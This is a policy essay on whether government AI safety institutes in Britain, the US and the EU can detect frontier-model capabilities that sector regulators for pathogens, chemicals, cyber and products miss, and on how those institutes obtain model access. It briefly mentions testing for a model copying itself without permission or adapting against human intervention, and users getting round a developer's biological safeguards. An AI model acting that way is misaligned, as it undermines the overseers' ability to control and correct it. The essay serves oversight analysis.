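# Can government AI safety institutes detect general capabilities that existing regulators miss?

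## General capabilities and the bodies that watch for them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for abilities that could endanger the public. Britain opened the first in November 2023 and the United States soon followed, while the European Union gave similar testing work to an office that also enforces the law. Sector regulators do most other public oversight of technology. A medicines agency has legal powers over drugs, an aviation authority over aircraft, and a nuclear inspectorate over certain materials and the sites that hold them. The institutes work across sectors because the most advanced AI models do not belong to any one sector.

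### Capabilities and uses

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks and is not designed for a single product or sector. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines it as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. Most people use such models through other products, such as chatbots, search pages or agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies make them.

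The developer of a frontier model trains it on a large body of text, code and images, trains it further on particular tasks, and then has to find out what it can do. Because the developer doesn't design each ability individually, nobody knows what a new model can do when training ends in the way an engineer knows what a pump is for.

A capability is different from its uses. Suppose a home baker gives a model a bread recipe, says the loaf came out flat, and asks which step went wrong. A good model will suggest that the water was hot enough to kill the yeast, or that the dough stood in a cold kitchen. Baking is one use of a general capability, which is finding the fault in a written procedure from a description of the bad result. The same capability works just as well for a brewer whose fermentation has stalled, a hospital technician whose blood test gives no reading, or a mechanic whose repaired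 brakes still squeal. Food inspectors, medical-device regulators and vehicle-safety agencies each have some authority over one of these uses, but none has authority over the capability itself, which became available to all four people the day the developer released the model.

A general capability is something a model can do across many uses and sectors. This creates a risk, because someone trying to fix a failed procedure for growing a pathogen needs much the same help as a technician fixing another lab procedure. A developer can train the model to refuse the pathogen request, but the model still has the ability to help if someone gets around that safeguard.

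### Evaluation, uplift and elicitation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testing whether a model can deceive a person is different from testing whether it does so without being told to. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, describes evaluations of abilities that help an attacker, abilities that could worsen harms to society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control, such as a model copying itself without permission or adapting to human attempts to intervene.

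Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In an invented example, 30 of 100 novices can rescue a failed loaf with a cookbook and a search engine, and 50 of 100 can when they also have the model, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the comparison group. The same model would look far more impressive if it were compared with no help at all, and a model that only repeats what any library holds may give no uplift.

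Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. A model that fails when a tester tries it once may succeed when it can search the web and try fifty times. Passing a test therefore proves that a model has an ability, but testers who see it fail may not have tried hard enough to elicit one. The UK government anticipated this problem in 2023 and put it on the new institute's research list as the "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do.

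### The three institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak's government set it up as the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, in the same month as the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The founding paper gives several reasons for a government to do this work itself. Developers tested their own models, but to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Only governments could run evaluations that touch on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge.

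The UK government intended the UK AISI to be an early warning system whose findings would help governments and companies make better decisions. The institute is not a regulator, and the government ruled out a role for it in determining regulation, declaring any system safe or taking responsibility for release decisions. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading models before and after release and reports its findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries.

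The name changed in February 2025, under a Labour government. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained why in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the team focused on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He also said these had always been the team's priorities, which is not quite right. The founding paper listed four areas for early evaluations, and one of them, societal impacts, included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute's current research still covers some societal questions, including AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience as AI spreads, alongside cyber misuse and model autonomy.

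The UK AISI has also changed departments. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved that department in July 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* places AI regulation with the enlarged business department. The people who test frontier models and the people who work on rules for AI used to share a department and are now in different ones.

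The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It was meant to develop tests and guidance for advanced models, with companies taking part voluntarily. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The centre stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

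The centre's third name came from a change in federal terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it the same day. Within two weeks CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's news report *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name on 12 October. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the new term covers everything in the old statutory definition of AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Its use in an American document therefore does not imply that a system is superintelligent in the literal sense.

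CAISSI is not a regulator either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks it with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign adversaries' systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. CAISSI is also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is a slightly odd duty for a testing body and could easily bring it into dispute with its European counterpart.

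The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but its working arrangements are less clear. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two former officials as saying that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. According to the earlier CNA report, three senior CAISSI officials were moving to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

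Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office is a regulator. The European Commission created it within its digital department in January 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, which European lawmakers were about to adopt. It remains there under the same name. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and since then the office has been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. It oversees general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

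These remits overlap most on weapons and cyber-attacks, and differ more on dangers that nobody has yet seen. The UK AISI was set up to avoid surprise, which at least implies looking for unfamiliar dangers. CAISI instead focuses on demonstrable risks, which points towards harms that someone can already show. The EU AI Office works from a law that names categories of risk, some of them very broad, such as loss of control.

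### The argument for dedicated bodies

The usual argument for creating bodies to detect general capabilities is that sector regulators lack the expertise to do so. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, is an early full statement of the reasoning behind this argument. It starts from three problems: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and a developer may not notice them before release; it is hard to ensure that a released model will do no harm; and capabilities spread, so a danger in one company's model may soon be in many people's hands. The paper therefore calls for scrutiny of the model itself, including a risk assessment before release and examination by outsiders, and for that scrutiny to continue after release as new information comes in. Jade Leung, a co-author, is now chief technology officer of the AI Security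 Institute.

By this reasoning, sector regulators encounter general capabilities late. A medical device regulator, for example, first examines a model when a company puts it into a device, months after the capability first existed. If a criminal uses the model on a laptop, there may never be a device to inspect. Even a regulator that wanted to look earlier would need staff who can run a frontier model and test its limits, working with experts in pathogens or network intrusion. If a dozen regulators each tried to build such a team, they would compete for the same few specialists and repeat one another's tests. A single body could test each model once and share the results.

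This is a reasonable argument, but the word "expertise" covers two different problems. A regulator may lack people with the skill to find a capability, or it may have no legal reason to look for one. Money and recruitment could fix only the first problem. A new institute without legal powers might face a difficulty similar to the second when a developer declines to cooperate. Anderljung and colleagues did propose powers, and discussed enforcement by supervisory authorities and licences for frontier models. Of the three institutes, only the EU AI Office has any such powers, and it has no general licensing power.

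In the UK AISI's founding paper, the UK government made a weaker claim than the argument above. It wrote that governments must develop their own sophisticated technical expertise, and that the institute would complement the existing approach to regulation. It did not base its case on any failing of sector regulators. The institutes also don't hold all the relevant knowledge. People who understand the harm often work in older bodies, and part of an institute's job is to bring them together with people who understand the models. The UK AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and CAISI coordinates with the US departments of defence, energy and homeland security, among others.

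### Five conditions of coverage

A government can be right that it needs a dedicated body and still end up with one that misses things. For an institute to cover a capability, in the sense that the public can rely on it there, five conditions have to hold at once:

1. The institute has access to the model, early enough for the result to matter and in a form that allows serious testing.
2. A test for the capability exists. Somebody must have thought of the capability, and then found a way to measure it without causing the harm in question.
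3. The result is valid. A low score has to mean that the model cannot do the thing, and a high score has to mean something outside the test as well.
4. The institute has enough skilled people, including people who may see secret information where a test depends on it, to do this for each important model as it appears.
5. Someone is able to act on the finding, whether that is the developer, a minister or a regulator, and can do so before the capability is in wide use.

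## What sector regulators can detect

A sector regulator starts examining someone after a particular event, which the law usually specifies. A laboratory might acquire a listed pathogen, a company might apply for a site licence or put a product on the market, or someone might report an injury, a theft or a break-in. Giving advice rarely counts. A microbiology textbook does not lead to an inspection of its publisher, and under most of the rules that follow, a model that explains the same material would not lead to an inspection of its developer.

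### Biology: germs, laboratories and DNA orders

The United States controls its most dangerous pathogens through the Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the agriculture department's inspection service. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent or toxin, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, generally has to register first. Officials then vet the people and inspect the laboratory. In its annual report for 2024, the program counted 230 registered organisations, 196 inspections and 8,902 people with active security assessments. It denied access to 18 people and passed 14 security matters to the FBI. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses turned out to be mistakes in the records, and the missing material in the ninth was recovered.

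This close supervision covers only a small group, all of whom have told the government what they hold. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a summary of an official notice, listed agents have turned up at least 100 times since 2003 in facilities that had not registered to hold them. Some of these finds are innocent, such as the forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s that workers found in 2014 while clearing out a storeroom near Washington. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would require people to report such discoveries, but this helps only after someone has made one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that unlicensed American laboratories have operated until someone discovered them by accident, and that border agents who seize suspect biological material have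 no standard protocol for identifying it.

The Select Agent Program cannot register a model that coaches a user through laboratory work, because the model has no agent or laboratory of its own. Other American rules do little to close this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those of the Select Agent Program. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts some high-risk research on pathogens, including research that starts from a computer-generated design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a model that could design new agents, unless a country or other entity of concern takes part.

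In Britain much of this work falls to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Laboratories must notify it before they begin certain work with genetically modified or hazardous organisms, and they need its consent for the most dangerous work. Its inspectors can enter premises, stop work and prosecute. Under separate counter-terrorism law, anyone who keeps a listed pathogen or toxin must tell the Home Office. All these duties depend on someone keeping, or planning to keep, an organism or toxin on their premises.

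Screening of DNA orders happens closer to the point where someone acts on advice. Companies make custom DNA for researchers, and a customer can paste the published sequence of a virus gene into an order form. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how the supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer looks suspicious, and then ships, delays or refuses the order. Many major suppliers do this voluntarily, but others do not, so a determined buyer only needs to find one supplier that does not screen.

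The White House tried to strengthen this on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screener that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution and can bring up to five years without federal funding.

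The policy is enforced through federal grants, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both grant recipients and other customers may well screen everyone, but it is not required to. A bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. British policy is weaker. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that the government had so far only issued guidance, in 2024, and that ministers were considering legislation.

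Buyers can also go abroad. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to meet them. That may be so, but even people who work full time on the problem have set modest targets. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that by 2030 their organisation, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

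Screening has holes, but it has one large advantage over testing models, because the supplier doesn't need to know which model the customer used, or whether they used one. A good screener would stop a dangerous order from someone using an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), even if no institute had ever tested it. Even with a well-written plan, an attacker still has to obtain the pathogen.

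How well the screen works depends in turn on what models can do. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from NIST that current screening tools might not detect dangerous AI-designed sequences. The people who maintain these tools therefore need someone to tell them about new design abilities, preferably before a customer uses them.

### Chemistry: a control that lapsed

American chemical security rules also used to have a physical trigger. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required a site to report to the Department of Homeland Security if it held more than a set quantity of certain chemicals. The National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program* puts the list at about 300 chemicals, including chlorine. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is unrelated to CAISSI)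 then decided which sites were high-risk.

*Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the programme worked. CISA had designated about 3,200 of roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each had to meet 18 performance standards, in areas such as perimeter fencing, access control and cyber security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections. When the programme ended, it was also continuously checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, and had found 13 who were on it.

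The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) records that the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, which stalled when a motion to consider it failed in the Senate. GAO found that the programme was still discontinued three years later. CISA cannot make a facility report its chemicals, admit inspectors or fix a weakness, and owners decide how much security they need. A voluntary scheme called ChemLock offers advice and training, but CISA has cut most of its on-site assessments.

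Even at full strength, CFATS would probably not have detected a model giving chemical advice. It was meant to stop terrorists from attacking or stealing from sites that held dangerous chemicals in bulk. Someone following a model's instructions at home would buy amounts well below the reporting thresholds and would have no industrial site to inspect. British law comes closer to detecting such a person, since members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and explosive ingredients, and shops must report suspicious purchases. But a shopkeeper who sees the purchase can't see whether a model advised the buyer.

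The lapse also weakens the argument, sometimes made against worrying about models, that physical controls will stop whatever the models fail to block, since this argument depends on those controls still being in place.

### Cyber: advice and incident reports

A person who uses a model to break into computers needs no germs or chemicals, so there is no supplier who could stop the attack. The main government cybersecurity bodies also have few powers over private companies. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly offers companies guidance and free services such as scanning for known flaws. GAO found that by May 2026 CISA had limited its on-site penetration testing (trying to break in, with permission, to find weaknesses) and its help with incidents because it lacked resources. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence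 agency GCHQ, likewise advises organisations and helps victims. Other bodies, such as the regulators for energy and communications, enforce British network-security law.

Safety institutes and sector regulators both learn a lot about what attackers can do from incident reports, but the reports come late. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* covers the prime minister's remarks to MPs after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government was treating as AI-enabled. He said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 alone than in the previous six months combined.

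Yet the public had first heard months earlier, from the developer Anthropic, that models could do this sort of thing. In an article on the King's Speech of May 2026, Lavanya Rangarajan of Policy Connect, a British policy organisation, noted that Anthropic had already announced Mythos, a model that could find zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to the software's makers), and had restricted access to it for that reason. Burnham did not link the November attacks to Mythos or any other model, and reports may have risen partly because people were looking harder.

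The NCSC is a partial exception to the pattern in biology and chemistry because, as an advisory body, it can study whatever it thinks matters. It does not have to wait for a licence application or a break-in before studying a frontier model, and it already works with the UK AISI. However, it has no power to make a developer hand over or change a model.

New legislation would mostly increase the number of incident reports. *UK outlines cyber & AI regulatory overhaul in King's Speech* (Tarre, 2026) describes a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would put new duties on data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and require more of them to report incidents. Rangarajan wondered whether the bill would take proper account of AI.

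Financial regulators have gone further than the argument so far might suggest. In September 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, published a review of how those firms were using, testing and preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities. The Bank of England published a companion article the same day, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. Neither document set new rules, but both regulators noticed a general capability and asked sensible questions about it without any new law. They did so through the firms they supervise, after the models had reached those firms.

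### Products: what the maker says it is for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products, and its authority over medical devices depends heavily on what the maker intends the product to do. A company usually needs the agency's clearance or approval before selling software for finding tumours in X-rays. Afterwards it must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA can inspect the company and, in serious cases, order a recall.

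These powers are stronger than any the UK AISI or CAISI has, but a general-purpose model generally won't trigger them if its developer makes no medical claims, even if many people ask it medical questions. If a manufacturer builds the same model into a device, the agency will want to know whether the device reads X-rays accurately, but it has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone fix a failed pathogen culture. Even an excellent review that the model passes honestly could miss this dangerous ability.

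Financial advice has a similar boundary, which the FCA evidently understands. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the evidence Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, gave to MPs in October 2026. Tools that give general information, rather than a recommendation for a particular person, currently fall outside regulation. Rathi said the boundary might eventually have to move, and that this was a question for society and Parliament as well as the FCA.

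### Who notices a more capable novice

Suppose a developer releases a model that makes novices much better at planning legally restricted laboratory work. (Uplift studies test whether real models do this.) One user is an untrained man in the United States who intends to cause harm. He works alone at home and pays for everything himself.

| Step | What there is to see | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|
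| The developer releases the model | No listed material, licensed site or medical claim | No sector regulator |
| The man questions the model for several weeks | His conversations | The developer, if it runs the model itself and monitors its use |
| He buys ordinary equipment | Ordinary purchases | Nobody, unless a seller grows suspicious |
| He orders synthetic DNA | A name, an address and a sequence | The supplier, if it screens; then the FBI, if the supplier reports him |
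| He obtains or makes a listed agent | Possession without registration, which is illegal | The Select Agent Program or the police, through a tip-off or by chance |
| An accident or attack follows | Sick people | Hospitals and public health agencies, then the police |

The FDA and CISA would not be involved, because he has sold no medical product and attacked no network. In Britain, the HSE would become involved at the same point as the Select Agent Program and face the same difficulty, since someone who intends harm is unlikely to notify it.

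The DNA order is the best chance of stopping him, but the new American policy may not apply to it. He has no federal grant, so he can use an uncertified supplier if he finds one willing to sell to him. A doctoral student with the same plan in a federally funded laboratory would face far more obstacles, including a requirement to use certified suppliers from October 2027, colleagues who might ask questions and, if the laboratory held listed agents, inspections. Existing controls work best on people inside institutions, but a model that helps novices matters most for people outside them.

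The developer could have seen the conversations long before the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported people using its models in ways that got round its biological safeguards. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. The case is still relevant because Anthropic found this in the use of its own models, which no laboratory inspector watches. If the man had run an open-weight model on his own computer, not even the developer would have seen the conversations.

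A sector regulator can prevent a harm and still miss the capability behind it. If the supplier does its job and the FBI arrests the man, the authorities learn about one man and one order. They don't learn that the model can do the same for its other users unless an investigator reads his conversations with it and then has somebody test it.

A cyberattack would give regulators even fewer chances to detect it than a biological attack would. The attacker would have no equipment or DNA to order, and the first outsider to notice might be the company whose network he had entered.

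### Skill and remit

Better-trained regulators would change some of this, though less than the usual complaint about their expertise suggests.

Few hard numbers on that expertise are available, and they are difficult to compare. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs called the £10 million the government had set aside to help British regulators respond to AI "clearly insufficient", particularly compared with the leading developers' UK revenues. Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, has told a UK parliamentary committee that Ofcom had 50 people working on data science and machine learning, as well as other technical staff. She did not think it had a major resourcing problem, though she stressed the need for partnerships with other regulators and academics.

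Some regulators now build their own AI systems. According to The National Law Review's *Agentic AI*, the FCA has an agent that will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions, using data sets that take in a billion rows a day. The Competition and Markets Authority has built a tool that searches public tenders for signs of bid-rigging. These regulators clearly have staff who can work with AI. But finding suspicious patterns in market data is a different task from eliciting a frontier model's most dangerous capabilities, and experience with one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

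The clearest recent figures from the United States concern the loss of long-standing sector expertise. GAO counted 214 CISA staff working on chemical security at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and 52 a year later, against 207 authorised posts. Some of those who left were veterans with expertise in the sector's risks. Chemical companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call with a security question. CISA's last documented assessment of risks to the sector dates from 2015, and a new draft, finished in February 2025, is on hold. An agency in this state would struggle to judge what a model's chemical advice meant in practice, and a team of machine-learning engineers wouldn't replace the expertise it lost.

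Regulators that are unwilling to act can look from outside as if they lack the skill. *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026) reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see approach" in January 2026, when 75% of British financial firms were using AI. According to National Technology News' *Regulators failing to protect UK from AI risks in finance, warn MPs*, the committee also criticised the government for not using the Critical Third Parties Regime, which gives regulators authority over outside companies that provide critical services to the financial sector. The regime had existed for more than a year, but the government had not designated any companies under it. The FCA did take some action eight months later, with its review of frontier models and cyber risk.

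Gaps in regulators' remits are harder to fix. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators are each responsible for addressing some of the harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them. That inquiry dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) examined frontier models and found no legislative framework for their safety. One of the ten gaps it listed is the absence of mandatory incident reporting. Most regulators rely on incident reports to prompt them to act, and Britain does not require them for the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar position in the United States, where Congress has passed no law creating broad regulatory authority over AI.

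The two problems are easier to tell apart if we imagine giving each body fifty excellent AI specialists. The NCSC could have them start work at once on any model they could get hold of. The FCA could use them to ask much better questions of banks, and perhaps of the banks' suppliers. The Select Agent Program would have almost nothing for them to do, because developers don't register models there and it has no authority to make them. The FDA could use them to review medical devices, but they would still have no reason to test whether the underlying model could help with weapons.

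Existing regulators nevertheless know things that an AI institute would need years to learn. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single AI regulator for every sector could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how industries as different as healthcare and legal services use the technology. They were writing about ordinary business uses, but their point applies at least as strongly to dangerous ones. An evaluator can establish that a model answers questions about a laboratory procedure correctly, but someone who has inspected laboratories for twenty years is more likely to know which steps defeat beginners, and therefore which correct answers would make a difference.

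## How the institutes get access to models

Inspectors and AI engineers could judge a model well together, but both need access to it first. A frontier model is a very large file of numbers stored on its developer's computers. Testers normally send it prompts over a network and read the replies, much as a customer does. The developer therefore decides whether testers get access, how long before release they get it, which version they test and which safeguards are on.

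The version an institute tests may differ from the one customers get, because a developer may keep training a model until shortly before release. The UK AISI, for example, has tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Safeguards that make a model refuse an attacker's questions also make it refuse a tester's, so evaluators need a version with reduced safeguards to measure what the model can do. If the model is closed, meaning it stays on the developer's servers, only the developer can supply that version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of this sort, in which the UK AISI ran the company's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off.

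### Britain: access by agreement

The UK AISI gets models because developers agree to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to compel developers to do so and that only legislation could change this. Ministers once planned to legislate. In a February 2025 interview quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, confirmed that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory, but nearly two years later they are still voluntary. Kyle was also confident that President Trump would not object to the change.

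Developers benefit from cooperating. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and a company would rather hear about these from a government tester than from an attacker. Cooperation has become more regular. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs raised reports that the institute could not get some developers' models before release, despite promises made at the Bletchley summit. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two months later a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable, a closely related model (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

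The government doesn't publish how many models it asked for, so it is hard to judge whether thirty is a lot. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied, in an answer also available on Parallel Parliament, that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing. There may be good commercial reasons for this, since a developer might not want rivals to know that a release is near. But as a result, the public usually can't tell when the institute has missed a model.

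### September 2026: the White House and British testing

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved organisations in Project Glasswing, a group it had formed after launching the original Mythos. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the UK AISI had not received the model. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week.

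In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). So the company had not singled out the British testers. De Zoete added that they still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

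On 24 September Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems to conflict with the British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American reviewers had already finished with that model. But the report itself seems sound, since a British official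 confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The American request is understandable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software will find them in the government's own software, and any government would want to fix those before more people, even friendly ones, get the model. But it broke with earlier practice. The two countries' institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

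On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the restriction after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the real gap may have been longer. Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days by 11 October. The Indian Express notes that Narayan did not name all the models under test. He named a Google model, whereas the first reports of the White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. So the UK AISI clearly went without one very capable model for some weeks, and may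 never have received it.

British testing now depends on the consent of both the developer and the US government. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* records MPs' warning in July that Britain risked losing access to technology "at the whim of its partners". Narayan said in October that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

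In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues that a legal duty to submit models for testing could lead developers to keep them out of Britain, leaving the government with "no one to regulate". He is right that British law has limits. It could hardly have reached a model that Anthropic offered to nobody in Britain. But Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 without having passed such a law, so holding back from legislation did not protect that access.

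### The United States: agreements with five developers

CAISI also relies on agreements. The first two, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the president's AI action plan. The agreements allow evaluations before release, further assessments after it and joint research.

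Five companies account for most frontier AI development in the United States, though a company can still decline to sign or stop cooperating. Little is public about the terms of the agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements and to stop publishing assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. Testing continued internally, but outsiders now have even less information about, for instance, which companies give the centre versions with reduced safeguards, and how early.

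The UK AISI and the American centre did assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly, and the UK AISI published the assessment on its website in late July.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed the order behind this reshuffle on 2 June 2026. Its third section, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up a separate route by which the government can see models early, and it works in steps:

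1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the American signals intelligence agency) and CISA lead work on a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
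3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
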